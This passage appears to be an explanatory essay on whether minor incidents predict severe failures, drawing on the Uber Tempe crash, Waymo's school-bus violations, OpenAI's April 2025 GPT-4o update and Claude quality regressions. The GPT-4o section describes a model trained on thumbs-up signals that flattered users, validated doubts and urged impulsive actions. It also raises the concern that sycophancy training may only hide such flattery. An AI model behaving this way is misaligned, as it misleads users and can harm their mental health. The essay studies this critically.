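Zillow could check its forecasts against thousands of sale prices, though only months later. A self-driving car company can't measure its fatal crash rate this way, because fatal crashes are rare and nobody would accept waiting for enough of them. Engineers and regulators therefore study less serious events, such as dented bumpers, traffic violations and moments when a human had to take over. These events are useful indicators only if they share causes with severe crashes.

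Two cases show how hard that is to judge. In March 2018, a prototype self-driving car from Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses, with no reported injuries.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 mph. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch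 the road. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The car's sensors had picked up Herzberg well before the operator looked up.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Would stay still, or travel along the next lane |
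| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still, then would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not work out that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict a crossing elsewhere if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian.

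Uber added the one-second delay because its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Before any very hard braking, the software paused to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator during the pause. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds available.

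Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

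### What the earlier crashes had in common with this one

Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving test cars in self-driving mode, from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. In two more, a passer-by vandalised a stopped car. Uber's car struck something in the remaining two. In one, the operator had taken control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. In the other, which seems to be the only case on the list where the software itself drove into something, the car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane.

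A car that is hit may still have driven badly. If it brakes for no visible reason, the driver behind may run into it. Some of the 25 rear-end crashes may have started that way, though the NTSB does not say so. If they did, engineers could have drawn the wrong lesson from them, because the obvious remedy for needless braking is to make the software slower to brake, and in Tempe it braked too little and too late.

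Minor collisions are more informative when the automated car is the one that hits something. Waymo recalled earlier software because its cars had run into gates, chains and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, nobody was injured in these collisions. But each one exposed a weakness in how the software handled obstacles, which might later have caused a more serious collision.

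The events most similar to Herzberg's death probably caused no damage. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving, and their training included such encounters. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. If an attentive operator braked for a pedestrian the software had misjudged, there was no crash to record, even though the software had failed in much the same way as it later did with Herzberg.

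Uber had a way to collect these near misses. After taking over in a hazardous situation, an operator could press an icon labelled "Critical" on the car's tablet. Engineers could have counted how often operators pressed it because of people outside crosswalks. They could also have searched the logs for objects that the software kept reclassifying. Either method would have produced data more relevant to the fatal failure than a list of rear-end crashes.

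### The human half of the safety system

Uber originally put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. In September and October 2017, it cut the crew to one. A new tablet had made note-taking simpler, and using one person per car allowed Uber to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second observer.

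Uber already had evidence that its operators were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers found these violations by reviewing video from cameras inside the cars, but they rarely reviewed it, and usually did so after somebody had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. The phone violations had more in common with the fatal crash than almost all of the 37 earlier events did, even though a phone violation looks nothing like a crash.

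The operator in Tempe had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward. But video from the camera in her car showed that, while the car was moving that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was watching the video live. Uber later installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. With such a system, Uber would have had over 20 minutes to act after that long glance.

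The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. A fall in takeovers might therefore mean that the software has improved, that the operator is paying less attention, or both. Anyone using takeovers as a leading indicator would also need to measure the operator's attention.

### An email five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an email to seven executives and lawyers, including the head of the self-driving unit. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology.

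Miller also complained that operators rarely lost their jobs for repeated infractions and that several seemed poorly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He recommended putting two people back in each car (The Verge Today, 2018). He cited a car that had swerved onto a pavement in Pittsburgh and kept driving, which he said the company "essentially ignored" for days. *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) reports that an Uber manager had replied that the company would look into Miller's claims and had a plan for reviewing them.

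Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. He wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", which would mean about a dozen events that month, while the NTSB listed 37 over a year and a half. The NTSB's list covers only cars in self-driving mode, and Miller may have included scrapes under manual control. A company needs to decide which accidents to count before it can set a sensible alarm threshold for them.

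Five days was enough time to park the fleet, as Uber did at all its sites the day after the crash, but probably too little to hire and train a second operator for every car. The problems Miller described were familiar long before his email, though, and the people who received it could have fixed them earlier. Uber had been using single operators for about five months and catching phone violations for almost a year. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' for more than a year.

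Before the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety on top of his main job, without a background in it. After the crash, Uber set up an independent safety department and let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

Miller's email seems more specific in hindsight than it was. His worry about badly supervised operators was close to what the NTSB later found, but a manager who read the email on 14 March would have learned only that the testing programme was careless, not that people crossing at night were in particular danger. That should still have been reason enough to act. Nobody died in the incidents that damaged cars in February, if Miller counted them correctly, so each dent was a poor predictor of a fatal crash the next day. But the dents and the poor discipline together were good evidence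 that Uber's safeguards were weak.

No outside body had the information to pursue the matter. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that the state had collected no data from companies to monitor their safety.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

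In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its warning signals on. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then drove on while the sign was still out.

Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the path. As at Cloudflare, a change to one part of a system had broken another part that used to work.

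Most of the fleet had the new version by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a school bus. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an Atlanta incident that reached the news, so the two may be the same event. In Atlanta, a car came out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the first federal investigation on 17 October and cites media reports as the reason.

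The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record any vehicle that fails to stop. By early December, the district had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, according to Good Morning America. Waymo listed 12 police or school citations that it connected with the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The district's count covers every recorded violation in one city, whatever the cause, while Waymo's covers only citations it traced to this fault.

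Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a correction across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. On 2 December it decided to issue a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put on record what Waymo believed was wrong and when it said the problem had ended. Regulators could then check later events against that date.

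### Violations after the fix

The Austin district had complained that five violations came after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November offering reassurance about its updates. All Global News dates the complaint to 20 November. If that date is right, some or all of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction, so they are weak evidence that it failed. CBT News reported another violation on 1 December, which is much stronger evidence because Waymo had updated every car by then.

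The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and kept its cars on the road. A pause would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, while the software correction could only remove the cause Waymo had found.

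NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, then sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another violation two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route.

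NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, had asked Waymo about this kind of arrangement 40 days earlier. It requested details of the role remote assistants play when a car meets a stopped school bus, and the criteria they use to decide whether the car may proceed. The request identified a possible weakness but did not put a safeguard in place.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. Most of the events it had identified in its first investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency closed its first investigation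 in favour of the new one. The query was still open in early December. The NTSB had also not finished its separate inquiry into the Austin events when it published its preliminary account in March.

The fact that most violations came after the fix does not show that they became more frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the period after the fix could span most of a year. In a hypothetical case with 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight school months after it, 60% came after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to fewer than four. More people would also have known to report violations once the story was in the news. Waymo may also have expanded its service in the meantime, which would put more of its cars near buses.

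The best denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle. The agency could use it to calculate a rate for each software version.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation.

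### What insiders and outsiders could see

At Uber, the people who saw the problem were employees, and their managers could postpone dealing with it. Austin's school district had its own cameras and answered to parents. Waymo could not keep the district's footage from the regulator, though it could dispute what the footage meant.

The district could see only what the cars did, though, so it could not know that a new prediction method had caused some violations and a person in Michigan had caused another. Waymo's engineers could find this out from their logs. NHTSA had the legal power to demand those logs and check the company's explanation against the district's count. Outside observers were therefore most useful at the beginning, when they made the problem hard to ignore, and after the fix, when they showed that the problem had continued.

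Outsiders don't deserve all the credit for the correction. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring 25 days before the federal investigation opened, and its engineers might have fixed the fault without outside pressure. The companies also differed in ways unrelated to outsiders, since Uber was testing a prototype in 2018 and Waymo was running a commercial service in 2025.

Outside monitoring also depends on somebody having a reason to record the relevant behavior. Austin's buses carried cameras because human drivers pass them too. Five other vehicles drove past the same bus on 12 January. No similar camera recorded how Uber's cars behaved around jaywalkers in Tempe. Official crash reports don't fill this gap, because they leave out cars that pass a bus without hitting anybody.

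### Do minor events share causes with severe ones?

Sometimes only luck separates a near miss from a severe incident. That is nearly true when a car passes a stopped school bus, because a child might step out at that moment. But Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. For a child to be hurt, that safeguard would usually have to fail too, and the number of violations is weak evidence of how often it would.

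In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school. NHTSA opened a separate investigation on 28 January, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA has not shown that the collision had the same cause as the school-bus violations, so those violations, which also involved Waymo cars and children, may not have been warnings of it. If the causes differed, fixing the software's behaviour around buses would not have protected that child.

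Events that look alike can have different causes, as the violations of autumn 2025 and 12 January 2026 did. An operator's phone violation on an uneventful drive can also share a cause with a very different event, the crash that killed Herzberg. Companies that count near misses only by type will miss both patterns. If the count falls after a repair, they may conclude that the danger has gone when they have removed only one cause. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to identify the causes of each school-bus event separately. This takes far more work than keeping a tally, but it is the only way to tell which events a given fix should have stopped.

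## GPT-4o, April 2025: testers' unease against good metrics

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them much more than the old one had, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Many of the people who tried the update before its launch liked it, whereas Austin's school officials objected to Waymo's violations as soon as they saw them.

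According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early feedback had made clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

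The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement. Neither statement identifies anyone harmed by the update. But in the second, OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger users' mental health.

### How the update was trained

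OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights determine which qualities take priority when they conflict.

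For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often informative, since users can usually tell, for example, when code doesn't run. But someone who asks for an opinion on their own poem has no correct answer to check the reply against, and may press thumbs-up because the reply was pleasant.

Suppose an honest reply about a weak poem gets 8 out of 10 from the main reward signal and 4 from users, while a flattering reply gets 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6, and training now encourages flattery even though nobody decided to reward it.

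OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers made many candidate versions and used evaluations to narrow them down. They then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. A version known internally as HH won.

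| Check | Result for HH | Could it reveal flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of ability and chat behaviour | Generally good | Hardly; OpenAI later said they were not broad or deep enough |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best candidates | Hardly; they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and were likelier to return daily | No; it measured approval |
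| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Yes |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the launch process | |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

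Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. The employees may also remember the concern as clearer than it was, because they were interviewed after the fault was widely known. The dates and wording of the Slack messages could settle the question, but the messages are not public.

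OpenAI had to decide whether to launch HH or hold it back solely because of the testers' impressions. It launched HH, citing trial users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares the company's account to a good outage postmortem and says its biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B test over the testers.

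The evaluations and the A/B test were almost useless for detecting flattery, because the evaluations barely covered it and the A/B test may have counted it as an improvement. The only real evidence came from the testers, who had a vague feeling that something was wrong. Since both sets of metrics were good, the decision must still have looked sensible at the time.

OpenAI does not say how many days before the launch the testers spoke up. The exact timing hardly matters, because the remedy was to postpone the update, which managers could have done at any time before the launch.

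### Measures that share the fault

An A/B test that measures approval cannot detect a fault that users approve of. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 people describe a business idea and choose between an honest model's answer and a flattering model's answer. In 900 cases the idea is sound, both models say so, and the votes split 450 to 450. In the other 100 cases the idea is bad, but the flattering model praises it while the honest model points out that it is bad, and 70 of the 100 people prefer the praise. The flattering model wins 520 to 480, and its entire lead comes from the cases in which it gave bad advice.

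A larger test would only measure that misleading lead more precisely. OpenAI's test was especially unlikely to expose the fault because one of its metrics, thumbs-up ratings, had also helped train the model. If users rated flattery highly in the training data, they will do so again in the test. Zillow's managers made a similar mistake when they took a rise in accepted offers as a sign of better pricing.

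Experiments support the idea that people like flattering advice, at least up to a point. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, but a company that measured only the ratings would have missed this and chosen the model that gave worse advice.

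*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reached a different result with 1,500 participants, who made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Talking to the ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial leanings on average, even though it mostly gave arguments in favour of them, so flattery does not always lead to worse decisions.

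The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a typical amount of flattery with much less, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. Approval may rise with flattery until people notice it, then fall. That could also help explain why HH did well in the A/B test but provoked immediate public complaints. Another possible explanation is that the average hid a minority who strongly disliked the change and were the most likely to complain online.

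In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users tire of flattery, but not if they become attached to it, because they would keep coming back and count as satisfied. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study cannot show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it suggests that frequent return visits are poor evidence of a healthy product.

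### How often is testers' unease groundless?

OpenAI has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. By the time of the second statement, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. OpenAI's account is consistent with testers saying that all five felt off, which would make their unease useless as a warning, or saying so only about the April update, which would mean they were right every time.

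Testers are likely to raise some false alarms, because they get used to the current model and any change in tone can feel wrong at first. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. A tester with the same reaction would have raised a false alarm, because the change was an improvement.

Testers may also miss faults that grow slowly. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman said soon afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Testers who compared HH with the March version would have noticed only the additional flattery. There is no public information on whether they had raised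 concerns about the March version, so their sensitivity is uncertain, as is their precision.

A company could measure both with fairly little effort. Before each launch, every tester would write down what seems wrong and how likely it is to cause a rollback or a serious complaint. After a few dozen launches, including minor ones, managers could compare the forecasts with what happened. The record would have to include the launches that caused no trouble.

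Even without such a record, OpenAI could have investigated the testers' unease without cancelling the update. Testers could have written a hundred messages containing bad plans or mediocre poems, sent them to both versions and counted how often each version praised them. This would probably have taken a few days, which would be worthwhile even if most such warnings prove false.

### What OpenAI changed, and flattery since then

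In its second statement, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise is hard for outsiders to check, because they may never hear about an update that testers stopped.

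The clearest measured improvement came with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main model that replaced it. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison is with the GPT-4o then in use, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April update.

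However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the final tests relied on a similar score, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the reduction a large improvement for now but raises the concern that such training will eventually make flattery harder to notice. Ratings from people who had no part in designing the score would be a better check.

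Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The measures on which HH had won included how likely users were to return each day.

More recent sycophancy figures from OpenAI are scarce. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which cover ChatGPT's default models from May and August, contain no sycophancy score. They report instead on emotional reliance, which is related but narrower. An announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* says an updated version improves on sycophancy but gives no number.

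The August document also describes a new conflict between tests and live experiments. One of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% of its replies complying with policy, down from 96.7%. Live experiments showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for the one in April 2025, because the live experiments measured bad replies as well as popularity. But it had already promised to investigate such discrepancies in the May document, in almost the same words.

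Research on other companies' models shows no steady decline in flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models from eight companies and found that all gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study which found that nearly half of language models' known weaknesses had faded but their tendency to agree with users had grown.

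OpenAI can now look for such faults before launch without asking users what they like. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and checking the replies for unwanted behaviour. Across 20 types of behaviour, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.5. The method misses very rare faults, but flattery like HH's would have been common enough to find if the checking system had been set up to detect it. OpenAI's announcement does not mention sycophancy. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

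## Claude, 2025 and 2026: user complaints that evaluations did not confirm

OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o before its launch, whereas customers noticed the problems with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's tests confirmed little of this, and the company took weeks each time to find the causes.

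The harms in these two episodes were worse answers and some wasted working time rather than injuries. The episodes are useful here because Anthropic published a postmortem of each, so we can compare what users said with what had gone wrong.

### What broke in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models. On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused many more to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so users whose first message was misrouted tended to have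 later ones misrouted too.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low misrouting rate can affect this many users. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance that at least one will be.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and picking from the likely ones. The setting sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

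The third fault came from new code for picking tokens. The servers used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, but a bug in the compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the chips) sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

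### What broke in 2026

The faults of 2026 were in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default "effort" from high to medium on 4 March. This setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered it because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen, but later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

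On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files while losing the record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

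Claude's coding got worse after Anthropic added a line to its system prompt on 16 April. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer.

| Fault | Began | First complaints | Fixed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | From 4 September; everywhere by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16%; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
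| Stray characters and broken code | 25 August 2025 | No separate date; complaints rose in late August | 28 August for Opus 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not stated |
| Wrong tokens picked | 25 or 26 August 2025 | As above | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | Not stated |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | 7 April | No figure; most users kept the default |
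| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | No separate date | 10 April | No figure; only sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | No separate date | 20 April | Not stated |

### From complaint to confirmation

| Date | Users | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | First complaints | Could not tell them from the usual level |
| 29 August | Complaints jump | Confirms a fault in Opus 4.1 |
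| 9 September | Complaints continue | Confirms two faults, including the one that began on 5 August |
| 17 September | | Publishes the first postmortem |
| Early March 2026 | Say Claude Code feels less intelligent | Begins investigating |
| 2 April | An outside engineer publishes a detailed analysis | Disputes part of it; fixes two faults by 10 April |
| 23 April | | Publishes the second postmortem, naming three causes |

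Anthropic confirmed the Opus 4.1 fault most quickly. Its notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), appeared on 29 August and covered a fault that had lasted from 25 to 28 August. The dates suggest that this was the wrong TPU setting, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first mentions the misrouting on 9 September, five weeks after it began. In 2026, about seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem.

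The complaints of early August could have been a leading indicator for everyone who ran into the fault at its peak on 31 August, more than three weeks later. However, the fault affected only 0.8% of requests in early August, so many of those complaints probably had nothing to do with it.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, wrote the analysis of 2 April. It covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to read less of the existing code before changing it, and blamed updates made in February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that one of those updates had only hidden the model's reasoning from view. Logs without visible reasoning could make Claude appear to have stopped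 reasoning.

Each was partly right. The symptoms Laurenzo described fit the faults Anthropic later confirmed, but the postmortem lists no change from February. Users can correctly notice that a product has got worse but misjudge when or why it happened.

### Why the complaints were hard to read

In both years, the faults overlapped and affected different people at different times. One developer could have serious problems for an afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing. Together, the reports looked like random problems with no single cause.

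Some people also complain when nothing has changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) lists the usual explanations: the initial excitement wears off, conversations grow too long for the model to handle well, and a user's code gets more complicated. Others suspected Anthropic of secretly saving computing power, which the company denied.

Anthropic's privacy rules limited what engineers could check by restricting their access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When a user submitted some in April 2026, Cherny read five and quickly ruled out the new default as the cause, because all five had used high effort. In the turns where Claude had invented details, it had not reasoned at all. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, which is not among the three causes in the postmortem.

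Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints with its own changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, the same day as the change in traffic, but engineers did not link the two at first because the change was routine.

### Why tests and staff missed the faults

Anthropic's usual checks in 2025 were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group. None revealed the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to the postmortem, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). If Claude makes a syntax error and then corrects it, a benchmark may record a success even if the error wasted ten minutes of a user's time.

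Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points, which hardly any test would detect. Even at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would fall by only 3.2 points.

A test with more tasks can detect smaller drops in performance. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker, set up in response to the 2025 postmortem, that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. With 50 tasks, the score has to change by about 13.8% to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 350 tasks the threshold is 4.8%, and with 1,400 it is 2.3%. By the same scaling, lowering the threshold to 3% would take 800 to 900 tasks, and random variation would still cause the test to miss a real 3% drop about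 half the time.

In 2026, the tests did detect one of the three problems. Anthropic had measured slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and accepted it in return for speed, but misjudged how much users would mind.

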